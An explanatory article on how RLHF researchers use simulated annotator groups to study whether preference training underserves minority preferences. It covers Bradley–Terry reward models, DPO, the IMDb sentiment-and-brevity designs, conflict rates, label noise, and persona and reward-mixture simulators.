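# Simulated annotator groups and minority preferences in RLHF experiments

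## What these experiments are and why annotators are simulated

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Training on many thousands of these choices shifts the model toward the kind of response people pick. But people disagree, and a group that supplies few of the choices may get a model that suits it badly. Researchers who study this risk often use simulated annotators, which are programs that choose between two responses in place of a person. They sort these programs into annotator groups whose members share one preference rule, which can be as simple as "prefer the shorter text". Because the researchers wrote the rules, they can check afterwards how well the trained model suits each group.

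*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small experiment with two simulated groups of film-review readers. One group likes positive reviews, and its preferences came from a sentiment classifier. The other likes short reviews, and its preferences came from comparing lengths. The first group supplied 80% of the preference data and the second supplied 20%. The researchers trained a single copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the mixture and graded its reviews for sentiment and length. The reviews were strongly positive and too long.

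### How preferences train a model

This training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, current version November 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, which scores any response. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score well. RLHF once dominated the work that follows pretraining. It is now used alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Lambert writes that it mostly governs style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", which are matters on which reasonable people differ.

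The data consist of preference pairs. Each holds a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label for the one an annotator preferred. Labels are choices and the reward model needs numbers, so researchers connect the two with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

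where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point about 73%, a lead of three points about 95%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every response to a prompt changes nothing. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people slip even when one option is far better.

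To fit the reward model, researchers minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. The loss is small when preferred responses score well above rejected ones. The average runs over every pair in the data, and no term in it records who supplied the pair. Fitting one reward model to everybody's pairs in this way, and then training on it, is single-reward RLHF.

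The last step trains the policy $\pi$ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the starting model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is reliable only near the kind of text it was trained on, and when the reward covers only style, the penalty has to keep the text coherent and on topic. Experiments with invented preferences depend heavily on this penalty. For example, if a rule rewards only brevity, an empty film review gets the highest reward.

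Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalized objective has a known solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that for the reward gives a sum of two terms. One is $\beta$ times the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability of writing the response divided by the starting model's. The other depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. Write $s_\pi(x,y)$ for the term with the ratio. It takes the place of the reward model's score, and the result is a loss on the policy itself:

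$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Training with the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, with larger updates for pairs the policy still ranks incorrectly. Like the reward-model loss, it averages over all annotators' pairs, so the majority's preferences may also outweigh those of a small group.

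### Where simulated annotators came from

Experimenters first used simulated labels to measure how well training worked. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between video clips a second or two long to train agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. They also trained agents with a synthetic oracle in place of the people, which always chose the clip with the higher reward in the underlying task. When a known reward generates the preferences, an experimenter can score the trained agent on that same reward instead of having to judge its behavior by watching it.

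Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to language models two years later. They trained a classifier to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones and used its log odds of "positive" as the true reward. Their simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest log odds from four continuations of a book passage. This let them measure how many choices a policy needs to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward, and they found that it needs 20,000 to 60,000. They could also estimate the best reward attainable at each distance from the starting model and see how far their training fell short of it.

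In the same paper, Ziegler and colleagues hired people to pick "positive and happy" continuations, trained a model on 5,000 of those choices, and compared it with the model trained on the review classifier. Human judges preferred the human-trained model in 77% of contexts. The judges came from the same labelling company as the people who supplied the training choices, which probably favoured that model. Still, the result was an early warning about simulated annotators, because the classifier for positive reviews was a poor substitute for what people meant by cheerful prose, even though cheerfulness is a very simple preference.

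In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the mock labeller with a large "gold" reward model. The experimenter defines the gold score as the true preference and uses it both to make labels and to grade the results. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimized text against those models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. Detecting the fall required many measurements of the true preference, which would have been expensive with human labels.

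Rafailov and colleagues used the version of the film-review task that most later work on groups adopted. The policy receives the opening of an IMDb review and must continue it positively, and a sentiment classifier determines which of two continuations is preferred. They chose this task because the classifier defines the true reward, which let them plot that reward against KL divergence. For summaries and dialogue, where the true reward is unknown, they instead asked GPT-4 which of two outputs was better.

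All of these simulated labellers represented a single set of preferences, though some researchers had added imperfections. *B-Pref* (2021), a robotics benchmark, included simulated teachers with deliberate irrationalities and reports that existing methods coped fairly well with perfectly rational teachers but poorly with the others. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, developed a method for simulated robots that does not need accurate oracle labels. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, prompted commercial language models to act as 13 different annotators and flipped a quarter of their choices at random. This variation was meant to imitate the ordinary inconsistency of a pool of crowdworkers, and none of the 13 represented a group with distinct preferences.

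To study groups that disagree, Chakraborty and colleagues kept the film reviews and the sentiment classifier and added a second rule, brevity, for a second group of simulated annotators. In their experiment, the group that prefers short reviews is the minority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reuses the task, but its majority cares only about brevity, while its minority wants both brevity and positive sentiment, with sentiment making up 70% of its score. Facts about real readers of film reviews don't determine which arrangement is right, and these experiments don't need them to.

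### What simulation buys and what it assumes

When training on real annotators' labels serves a group badly, there are several possible explanations. The group's members may have answered carelessly, they may disagree among themselves, or the training may have averaged their preferences away. Human labels are often noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues labelled four-way comparisons themselves, they agreed with one another only about 60% of the time. An experimenter who simulates the annotators chooses their preferences, and so can rule out the other explanations one at a time. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) programmed 60 raters to like concise, detailed or technical answers so that they could separate the effect of aggregation from annotation noise and demographic confounds. They concede that this also limits how far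 the result generalizes.

Simulation also lets researchers set the size of each preference group. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes 40 simulated clients in four groups, formed by crossing elementary or PhD-level explanations with humorous or plain ones. One condition splits the clients 15/15/5/5, so that few want PhD-level explanations. The same work also uses human judgments of Reddit summaries. Those annotators have identifiers, but their preference groups are unknown, so researchers cannot vary the groups' sizes. Even with simulated annotators, this control depends on the experiment's design. Gopinadh and colleagues report results for a "majority" and two "minorities", but they assigned exactly 20 raters to each programmed preference, so those names cannot come from the number of raters.

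Simulated annotators are also cheaper. Dubois and colleagues put the price of simulated preferences at $6 per 1,000 outputs, about a fiftieth of what crowdworkers cost, and a classifier or a word count costs even less. A fixed rule also gives the same label every time, so a researcher can rerun an experiment with a minority share of 10% instead of 20% and attribute any change in the results to the share. Dubois and colleagues said explicitly that they wanted simulated data to compare methods cheaply and apply the lessons to human feedback, not to train good models. Those lessons carry over only as far as the simulated annotators resemble people.

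Simulating annotators builds in assumptions that may not hold for real people. One is that the groups exist. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of work on representing human disagreement, point out that a plausible synthetic persona is not a sampled respondent, and that generating many personas does not estimate how common each is among people. An 80/20 split in an experiment is therefore a setting that the researchers choose, like a learning rate. Another assumption is that members of a group agree. Gopinadh and colleagues set agreement within their groups at 80 to 85%, and a group simulated by a classifier or length rule has complete agreement. This makes simulated labels more consistent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, since under that model the choice between two similarly scored responses is nearly random. Gao and colleagues always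 labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, which left their reward models miscalibrated, so they had to rescale them afterwards.

The assumption that an annotator's rule is its preference seems the hardest to check. A simulated annotator has no separate preference that its rule could misreport. People, by contrast, may have no settled preference to report, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues from decades of survey research. Respondents answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from real rating data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Even consistent annotators may interpret a question differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean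 informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. In the data they look like two groups with opposed values, but the remedy is a clearer question rather than a fairer training algorithm.

### Two questions to keep apart

An experiment with simulated groups can show whether an algorithm fails a group when the preferences and proportions are as stated. Only evidence from people can show whether real preferences and proportions are anything like that. Papers in this field easily move from the first kind of claim to the second without that evidence, usually between the results and the conclusion.

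Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) asked both questions in one study, *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*. Their method fits one reward shared by all users plus a personal deviation for each user. They first tested it on 60 invented personas with preferences they had assigned, which were opposed on 37% of the response pairs. In one run, a single shared reward predicted 52% of held-out choices, hardly better than guessing, while each persona's own fitted reward predicted 91%. Across four runs, a persona's own reward predicted its choices more accurately than a randomly chosen other persona's reward did, by 40 percentage points on average. So a single shared reward fails when preferences conflict this much, and the method can detect the conflict.

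Eldagla and colleagues then applied the method to PRISM and Community Alignment, two large collections of judgments from real people in many countries. The personal rewards added approximately nothing. That result alone could mean either that the method cannot detect individual tastes or that the population has none. The planted personas make the first explanation less likely, as does a further check in which they injected an artificial preference into the PRISM data and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They add that real differences could still exist in a weaker form, or in one their method does not capture.

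## Building the sentiment task step by step

The film-review task uses public data and small public models, so anyone can rebuild it. These steps turn the openings of real reviews into labelled preference pairs:

1. Take the training reviews from IMDb, a dataset of film reviews written by real people, and cut each to its first 2 to 8 tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. This opening is the prompt.
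2. Sample two continuations of the prompt from a copy of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews.
3. Score both continuations for sentiment with a classifier, and measure their length.
4. Assign the pair to an annotator group at random, in proportion to the groups' intended shares of the data.
5. Compute that group's gold score for each continuation, and label the one with the higher score as preferred.

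### Models and settings

*SharedRep-RLHF* adopts its short openings from Rafailov and colleagues. A prompt such as "The acting in this film" leaves open whether the reviewer liked it, so two continuations can differ widely in sentiment. A longer prompt would often reveal the reviewer's opinion. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) describes a related task that uses whole first sentences as prompts, but its simulated groups differ in their preferences for detail, directness and balance, and none simply prefers positive reviews.

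The policy in *SharedRep-RLHF* starts from *GPT2-IMDB*, a version of GPT-2 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face that was fine-tuned on IMDb reviews for one epoch (one pass through the data). It therefore writes recognizable film reviews before preference training begins. According to the model card, its creator joined all the comments into one training file, so anyone who tests on held-out prompts should check that the model was not trained on the reviews they come from.

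Small models may not be good enough. Rafailov and colleagues moved to a larger GPT-2 and a larger sentiment classifier because the default ones produced low-quality text and somewhat inaccurate rewards. They also sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and labelled all six possible pairs, which makes 150,000 pairs. This requires fewer samples than generating two new texts for every pair, but if a fixed rule assigns the labels, the six labels follow from one ranking of the four texts. They carry less information than labels on six unrelated pairs, and a researcher should put all six pairs in either the training set or the test set.

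The sampler also needs minimum and maximum lengths. Hugging Face's *PPO-GPT2-IMDB* is a public model trained only for positive sentiment, with the same starting model and classifier as *SharedRep-RLHF*. FriendliAI, which hosts a copy, lists continuations of 4 to 16 tokens. The minimum prevents empty reviews. IMDb reviews usually run much longer than 16 tokens, and if nearly every continuation reaches the maximum, a group that prefers brevity will have little difference in length to judge.

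For sentiment, *SharedRep-RLHF* uses Hugging Face's *distilbert-imdb*, a small classifier that labels 92.8% of IMDb test reviews correctly. Those are whole reviews written by people, and the classifier may be less accurate on the GPT-2 fragments used in the experiment. Such errors cannot make the gold score wrong, but they affect how the result should be described. If the classifier often mislabels fragments, the experiment is about a group that prefers whatever the classifier scores highly, which may not be positive reviews.

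*SharedRep-RLHF* then follows the usual training steps. It fits the reward models for 5 epochs, with a batch size of 512 and a learning rate of 0.005. It then uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the policy for 3 epochs, with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.000003. The KL penalty coefficient, $\beta$, is 0.05.

### Two designs

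The classifier's probability that a review is positive is $s(x,y)$, and the review's conciseness is $c(x,y)$, which rises as the text gets shorter. The two main versions of the task differ in how they turn these quantities into gold scores.

| | Chakraborty and colleagues | *SharedRep-RLHF* |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's gold score | $s$ | $c$ |
| Minority's gold score | $c$ | $0.7s + 0.3c$ |
| Minority share | 20% | 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% |
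| Starting policy | GPT-2, fine-tuned on IMDb until convergence | GPT-2, fine-tuned on IMDb for one epoch |
| Base of the reward model | The same fine-tuned GPT-2 | GPT-2 |
| Unit of length | Tokens | Characters |
| Labels | Higher gold score always wins | Higher gold score always wins |

Findings about "the minority" therefore concern a different preference in each design. *SharedRep-RLHF* uses both designs, rebuilding the earlier one to show a weakness of the earlier method and then switching to its own for the main comparison.

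The switch suits the new method, which learns what the groups have in common. In the second design both groups value conciseness, and *SharedRep-RLHF* notes that its method is built to exploit this. The groups in its other two tasks also share a preference, for correct answers in grade-school mathematics and for helpfulness in dialogue. Such tasks are a reasonable way to show that the method works as intended, but they give less reason to expect the same gain where groups have nothing in common.

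### Four pairs labelled by hand

Four invented pairs show how the gold scores work. The numbers after each continuation are an invented sentiment score and its actual length in characters. The conciseness score here is $c = 1 - \text{length}/100$, so 20 characters score 0.80 and 60 characters score 0.40.

| Pair | Prompt | Shorter continuation | Longer continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I watched this | twice, and loved it. (0.95; 20) | on a plane, and wished that I had just slept through it all. (0.05; 60) |
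| 2 | The acting in this film | is wooden and stiff. (0.05; 20) | is superb, and the final scene alone is worth the admission. (0.95; 60) |
| 3 | My kids | really enjoyed this. (0.93; 20) | adored every minute of it and asked to see it again at once. (0.98; 60) |
| 4 | The plot | follows two sisters who run a fish shop. (0.55; 40) | follows two sisters who run a hotel in Rome. (0.50; 44) |

The two designs have only three different rules between them, because the minority in one and the majority in the other both use the brevity rule.

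| Pair | Sentiment only (first design's majority) | Brevity only (first design's minority, second design's majority) | 70% sentiment, 30% brevity (second design's minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |
| 2 | Longer | Shorter | Longer |
| 3 | Longer | Shorter | Shorter |
| 4 | Shorter | Shorter | Shorter |

The designs differ on pair 3. The longer review is slightly more positive, so the sentiment rule picks it. The mixed rule gives the longer review $0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.806$ and the shorter one $0.7 \times 0.93 + 0.3 \times 0.80 = 0.891$, so it picks the shorter one. The 0.05 gain in sentiment does not make up for 40 extra characters. In pair 2 the sentiment gap is 0.90, and the mixed rule picks the longer review by 0.785 to 0.275.

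### How often the groups disagree

The conflict rate is the fraction of preference pairs on which two groups choose different responses. In the first design, the groups disagree on pairs 2 and 3, so the conflict rate is 50%. In the second, they disagree only on pair 2, so the rate is 25%.

Each pair in the training data usually has only one group's label, so researchers can't calculate the conflict rate from the labels alone. With simulated annotators, they can apply both groups' rules to every pair and count the disagreements. Real annotators from both groups would have to judge the same pairs.

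For the same pairs and the same measure of length, the second design cannot produce more conflict than the first. When the shorter review is also the more positive one, all three rules select it. Conflict can arise only when the longer review is more positive. The first design then always produces a conflict, while the second produces one only if the sentiment gap is large enough to outweigh the difference in length.

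A simple formula gives a rough idea of the rate before any sampling. Take the difference in gold score between the two responses in a pair, once for each group, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between these two differences across pairs. If they follow a joint normal distribution centred on zero, then

$$\text{conflict rate} = \frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi}.$$

Two groups disagree on every pair when their preferences are exactly opposed ($\rho = -1$), on half when their preferences are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), and on fewer than half when their preferences overlap ($\rho > 0$). If sentiment and conciseness are independent and vary equally, the second design has a $\rho$ of about 0.39 and a conflict rate of about 37%. These figures are approximate because real classifier scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1.

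The first design seems close to the unrelated case. Chakraborty and colleagues plotted the sentiment and length of chosen and rejected reviews for each group. Chosen and rejected reviews had similar sentiment in the brevity group's pairs and similar length in the sentiment group's pairs. If sentiment and length are unrelated in the sampled text, the two groups disagree on about half of the pairs.

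Even so, a single response can please both groups. "Twice, and loved it", for example, is both short and positive. The conflict arises because many of the pairs that GPT-2 happened to generate offer a choice between a short review and a positive one. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* instead includes one group that prefers long, detailed continuations and another that prefers short, direct ones, and no continuation can be both long and short. Satisfying both groups in the sentiment task therefore doesn't show that a method can resolve a real conflict of interests, because the method may only have found a response that suits both.

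### How to put length on a scale

For a group that cares only about brevity, the scale for length doesn't affect labels of this kind, because any score that falls as length rises picks the same winner. The scale matters a great deal for the second design's minority, because the rule adds a conciseness score to a probability.

*SharedRep-RLHF* describes its measure of conciseness as normalized and based on character length, but gives no formula. Its conference version defines conciseness as response length. Anyone repeating the experiment should look for the formula in the researchers' public code, because the choice can change the labels. If the formula divides length by 1,000 characters instead of 100, the difference in conciseness in pair 3 shrinks from 0.40 to 0.04, and the mixed rule switches to preferring the longer review, by 0.968 to 0.945. The switch happens once the divisor passes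 about 343 characters. With a divisor of 1,000, the second design's conflict rate on the four pairs doubles from 25% to 50%, even though the 70/30 weights are unchanged.

The formula for the conflict rate shows the same effect over a whole dataset. If conciseness varies only a quarter as much as sentiment, the rate rises from about 37% to about 47%. The minority then behaves almost like a group that cares only about sentiment, and its 30% weight on conciseness has little influence.

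Another option is to normalize within each pair, giving the shorter response 1 and the longer one 0. The mixed rule then picks the shorter response unless the longer one's sentiment score is more than 0.43 higher. This makes the four extra characters in pair 4 count as much as the forty in pair 1, which seems a strange preference. It is probably better to divide both quantities by their standard deviations across the sampled text, so that 70% and 30% describe how much each one affects the choices.

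### Hard or noisy labels

Both film-review designs use hard labels: the response with the higher gold score always wins, however small its lead. The near tie in pair 4 produces the same kind of label as the glaring difference in pair 1. The alternative is to treat the gold scores as inputs to the Bradley–Terry model and draw each label at random. For a group with gold score $g$,

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(k\,[g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)]\big),$$

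where $k$ sets how sharply the group distinguishes between responses. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* uses this form. Its researchers generated eight continuations for each of 8,000 prompts with Flan-T5, a Google language model, and computed each group's preference probabilities for every pair of continuations. With eight candidates there are 28 pairs per prompt, or 224,000 in total.

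The value of $k$ must be chosen carefully, because gold scores between 0 and 1 are never more than one point apart. With $k = 1$, the sentiment group would prefer the bored airline passenger in pair 1 about 29% of the time. With $k = 10$, it would almost never do so but would still choose the less positive review in pair 3 about 38% of the time, which looks more like a person with a mild preference. Flipping a fixed share of labels, as Dubois and colleagues did with their prompted annotators, makes mistakes as common on obvious pairs as on near ties.

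Hard labels also affect the scale of the reward model's scores. If a group's labels always follow its rule and the reward model can reproduce that rule, further training can always lower the loss by spreading the scores further apart, so their size depends partly on when training stops. Larger scores also weaken the KL penalty in practice, since the policy is optimized for the reward and the penalty together. Two groups' reward models may therefore differ in scale for reasons unrelated to how much either group cares.

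Noise also affects the conflict rate. Two annotators from the same group who each choose the better response 73% of the time will disagree on 39% of such pairs, so counting disagreements between noisy labels would show conflict within a single group. Computing the conflict rate from gold scores, before drawing any labels, is safer.

Bradley–Terry noise still makes human error look too benign, because its mistakes are independent and become rarer as the gap between responses grows. In two collections of real ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistency that was systematic and biased in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had only made random errors around the same average opinion, removing them should have changed the averages much less. An experiment with Bradley–Terry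 noise can test whether a method handles random errors, but it provides little evidence about how the method handles errors biased in one direction.

### Total variation distance

Chakraborty and colleagues measure how far two groups differ with the total variation distance, a standard way of comparing probability distributions. For groups $a$ and $b$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p_a, p_b) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_z \big|p_a(z) - p_b(z)\big|,$$

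where $z$ runs over the possible outcomes. A preference pair has only two outcomes, and their probabilities add up to one, so the sum reduces to the difference between the groups' probabilities of choosing the first response. If one group chooses it 90% of the time and the other 20%, the distance is 0.7. Chakraborty and colleagues use the distance in a proof that a single reward model must fit some group badly. With two groups, the guaranteed misfit grows in proportion to the distance between them.

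With hard labels, every probability is 0 or 1, so the distance on a pair is 1 if the groups disagree and 0 if they agree. The average distance over pairs therefore equals the conflict rate, which on the four pairs above is 0.50 for the first design and 0.25 for the second.

With noisy labels, the two measures differ. At $k = 10$, the average total variation distance is 0.41 for the first design and 0.32 for the second, so the designs look much more alike. Pair 3 accounts for most of the change. In the second design both groups favour the shorter review, but the brevity group chooses it 98% of the time and the mixed group only 70%. The total variation distance reflects this difference in strength, but the conflict rate does not. A paper that uses noisy labels should report both measures, along with $k$.

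### Same prompts or different ones

*SharedRep-RLHF* randomly splits the IMDb data between the majority and the minority, so each prompt belongs to one group. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* has every group score the same candidates.

When groups label the same prompts, their labels can be compared directly, because any difference must come from the groups' rules. Giving each group separate prompts is closer to ordinary data collection, where most pairs get one annotator's judgment, and it gives more variety for the same number of labels. But a small group then sees few prompts. IMDb has 25,000 training reviews, so a 1% minority would get about 250, and chance differences between those prompts and the rest could affect the result.

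If the groups get different prompts, the split must be random. Suppose a researcher gave the openings of favourable reviews to the sentiment group and those of unfavourable reviews to the brevity group. The reward model could learn to use the opening to predict which rule applies, and the policy could write long, positive continuations for some prompts and short ones for others. Each group would appear well served on its own prompts, even though the experiment never required a trade-off between their preferences.

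### Ways the build goes wrong

Sentiment and length may be correlated in the sampled text. If longer continuations tend to be more positive, the groups conflict more than expected from the design. By the formula above, a correlation of 0.5 between the differences in length and sentiment would raise the first design's conflict rate from one half to two thirds, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to one third. With the negative correlation, training on the majority's labels would also shorten the reviews, so the minority would seem to fare well only because of how the text was sampled. Plots like those of Chakraborty and colleagues show an overall correlation before training begins.

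Pooling all pairs may also hide a correlation between length and score. A longer text gives the classifier more evidence, so its score may move closer to 1 for favourable reviews and closer to 0 for unfavourable ones. These effects could cancel out across all pairs, but longer favourable reviews would still score higher than shorter ones, and a policy trained for positive sentiment writes mostly favourable reviews. Checking the correlation separately for favourable and unfavourable reviews, and again on the trained policy's output, could reveal this.

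The policy must also be able to end a review itself by producing an end-of-text marker, and the sampler must stop when it does. Some programs instead pick a random stopping point for each continuation. The sampled pairs then differ in length and the brevity group's labels look sensible, but the policy can't end a review early. It can only use shorter words, which helps only if the experiment measures length in characters. A researcher could easily mistake the policy's failure to shorten its reviews for neglect of the minority.

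Finally, the classifier may reward stock phrases. If "highly recommended" reliably raises its score, a policy can learn to add the phrase to every review, even those that make no sense, and the sentiment group's gold score will rise while the reviews get worse. A second classifier offers a partial check. Hugging Face's *gpt2-imdb-sentiment-classifier* labels 93.9% of IMDb test reviews correctly, and its creator trained it with the same script as the classifier in *SharedRep-RLHF*. If a policy's score rises on the classifier that made the labels but not on the second one, the policy has probably learned the first classifier's quirks. But both classifiers were trained on the same reviews and may overvalue the same phrases. Using a classifier trained on other kinds of text, or reading a few dozen of the reviews, would be a stronger check.

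## Other ways to simulate annotators

A program can count characters and a classifier can score sentiment, but there is no known formula for whether a ten-year-old would follow an explanation. A scoring rule also gives every member of a group the same preferences. Researchers who want subtler preferences, or more than a few groups, have tried four substitutes for scoring rules.

| Simulator | How it produces a label | Main cost | Disagreement it can express |
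|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Compares two computed scores | Almost nothing | A few sharply defined groups |
| Prompted language model | Reads both responses and picks one on behalf of a described person | At least one model call per label | Anything a prompt can describe |
| Mixture of reward models | Compares two weighted sums of scores | Scoring each response once with every reward model | Any number of users who differ by degrees, but in ways that are hard to name |
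| Synthetic population | A language model picks or writes the preferred response for a demographic profile | Writing the profiles, plus model calls for every label | Whatever the model associates with the profile |
| Survey answers | Samples from a real group's recorded answers | Almost nothing once the survey exists | Differences between real groups, on fixed questions |

### Language models prompted with a preference

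Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, wrote three sets of opposed preferences that later researchers have reused:

| Set | Preference A | Preference B |
|---|---|---|
| P1, expertise | An elementary school student can easily understand the response | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| P2, informativeness | The response is concise | The response leaves out no background |
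| P3, style | The response is friendly and funny | The response is unfriendly |

They took 10,000 instructions and had a language model write two responses to each, with one of the six preferences in its prompt. GPT-4 then chose the response that fitted the preference better. Each simulated user holds one preference from each set, which makes eight kinds of user, such as one who wants expert, concise and friendly answers.

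Each instruction had two responses written for the preference, one neutral response and one negative response. The reward model trained on four comparisons among them, and GPT-4 decided only the one between the two responses written for the preference. The researchers fixed the other three in advance, ranking a response written for the preference above the neutral and negative ones, and the neutral one above the negative one. Most of the labels therefore follow from how the responses were written, and are probably cleaner than GPT-4's judgments of ordinary text would be.

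The two sides of each set also conflict more than the film-review groups do. A review can be both short and positive, but an answer that is easy for a child can't also be one that only a specialist understands. If the two responses in a pair differ in difficulty, the P1 groups should disagree almost every time. This is a hard test of a training method but not a very realistic one, because few people ask for unfriendly answers.

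Chakraborty and colleagues reused the three sets for their larger experiments, with GPT-4 again as the annotator. Each group has 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. All 40 share one preference and seem to differ only in which pairs they labelled, so each group is in effect a single annotator.

Jang and colleagues used their eight kinds of user to compare ways of personalizing a model. One method trains a single policy on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's preferences in the prompt. The other trains a separate policy for each preference and averages the parameters of those that match what the user wants. When GPT-4 was the judge, the averaged policies had the highest average win rate, at 55.2% against 52.5% for the single policy. When 24 crowdworkers were the judges, the single policy came first, by 58.7% to 55.3%. A researcher who relied on the simulated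 judges would therefore have recommended a different method, though the gaps are small and come from only 50 test prompts.

A prompted model normally returns a choice without a score, so the experimenter has no gold score to grade with. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) recovers scores from repeated choices. A language model plays each simulated student from a profile written in English and compares answers from six styles of tutor. Language models are sensitive to the order of the options and the letters that mark them, so the researchers present each comparison in four arrangements and sample four choices from each. They combine the 16 choices into a probability, then fit a Bradley–Terry score for each answer to the probabilities for all 15 pairs of tutors.

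This gives each student a graded preference, but a group of 350 different students with 24 questions each requires about half a million model calls. The scores also depend on the model simulating the students. When Puech and colleagues tried a second model on 204 comparisons, it disagreed with the first on nearly one in five.

Another option is to replace the description with examples. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gives a language model some of a real evaluator's past judgments and asks it to continue in the same way. The model matches only about half of that evaluator's labels, on a task with at least three possible labels.

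### Mixtures of reward models

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, build users without any description. They start from ten public reward models, which score the same response differently because different developers trained them. A simulated user $i$ is a set of weights $w^i_1, \dots, w^i_{10}$ that add up to one, and the user's gold score is

$$R_i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b\, R_b(x,y),$$

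where $R_b$ is the score from reward model $b$. The dataset has 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, all from strong language models, so that taste matters more than obvious quality. Scoring everything takes about 832,000 evaluations. After that, a new user costs only ten random numbers, and the researchers typically simulate 1,000 at a time.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random shares of a whole. Its parameter $\alpha$ controls how mixed the users are. With $B$ reward models, the squares of a user's weights add up on average to

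$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+B\alpha}.$$

The expected sum of a user's squared weights would be 1 if every user followed a single reward model and $1/B$ if every user weighted all $B$ models equally. With ten models and $\alpha = 0.01$ it is 0.92, so the population is close to ten separate groups. The personalization experiments use $\alpha = 0.05$, which gives 0.70, about the same as a user with weights of 0.82 and 0.18. With $\alpha = 1$ it falls to 0.18, and users differ much less from one another.

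Zollo and colleagues use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model, so their design doesn't make any model's preferences a minority taste. An experimenter could create a minority by using unequal parameters. With two reward models and parameters of 0.08 and 0.02, about 20% of users would mostly follow the second model, and a few would give both models substantial weight.

As with the 70/30 rule for film reviews, the weights mean little unless the scores are on comparable scales. In Eldagla and colleagues' simulator, the scales of different concepts varied by a factor of five, so they standardized the scores before applying the weights. It is also hard to say what the users disagree about. Statistical analysis showed that most of them like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, but no user has a preference as easy to state as "prefers short reviews".

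Zollo and colleagues argue that prompting a model with personas produces preferences that are more uniform than people's. To test this, they gave 1,000 personas to one reward model and compared the resulting preferences with those of 1,000 mixture users. One of the eight responses won a majority on about half of the prompts among the mixture users and on about 90% among the personas. At least five responses were someone's favourite on roughly 60% of prompts among the mixture users and 30% among the personas.

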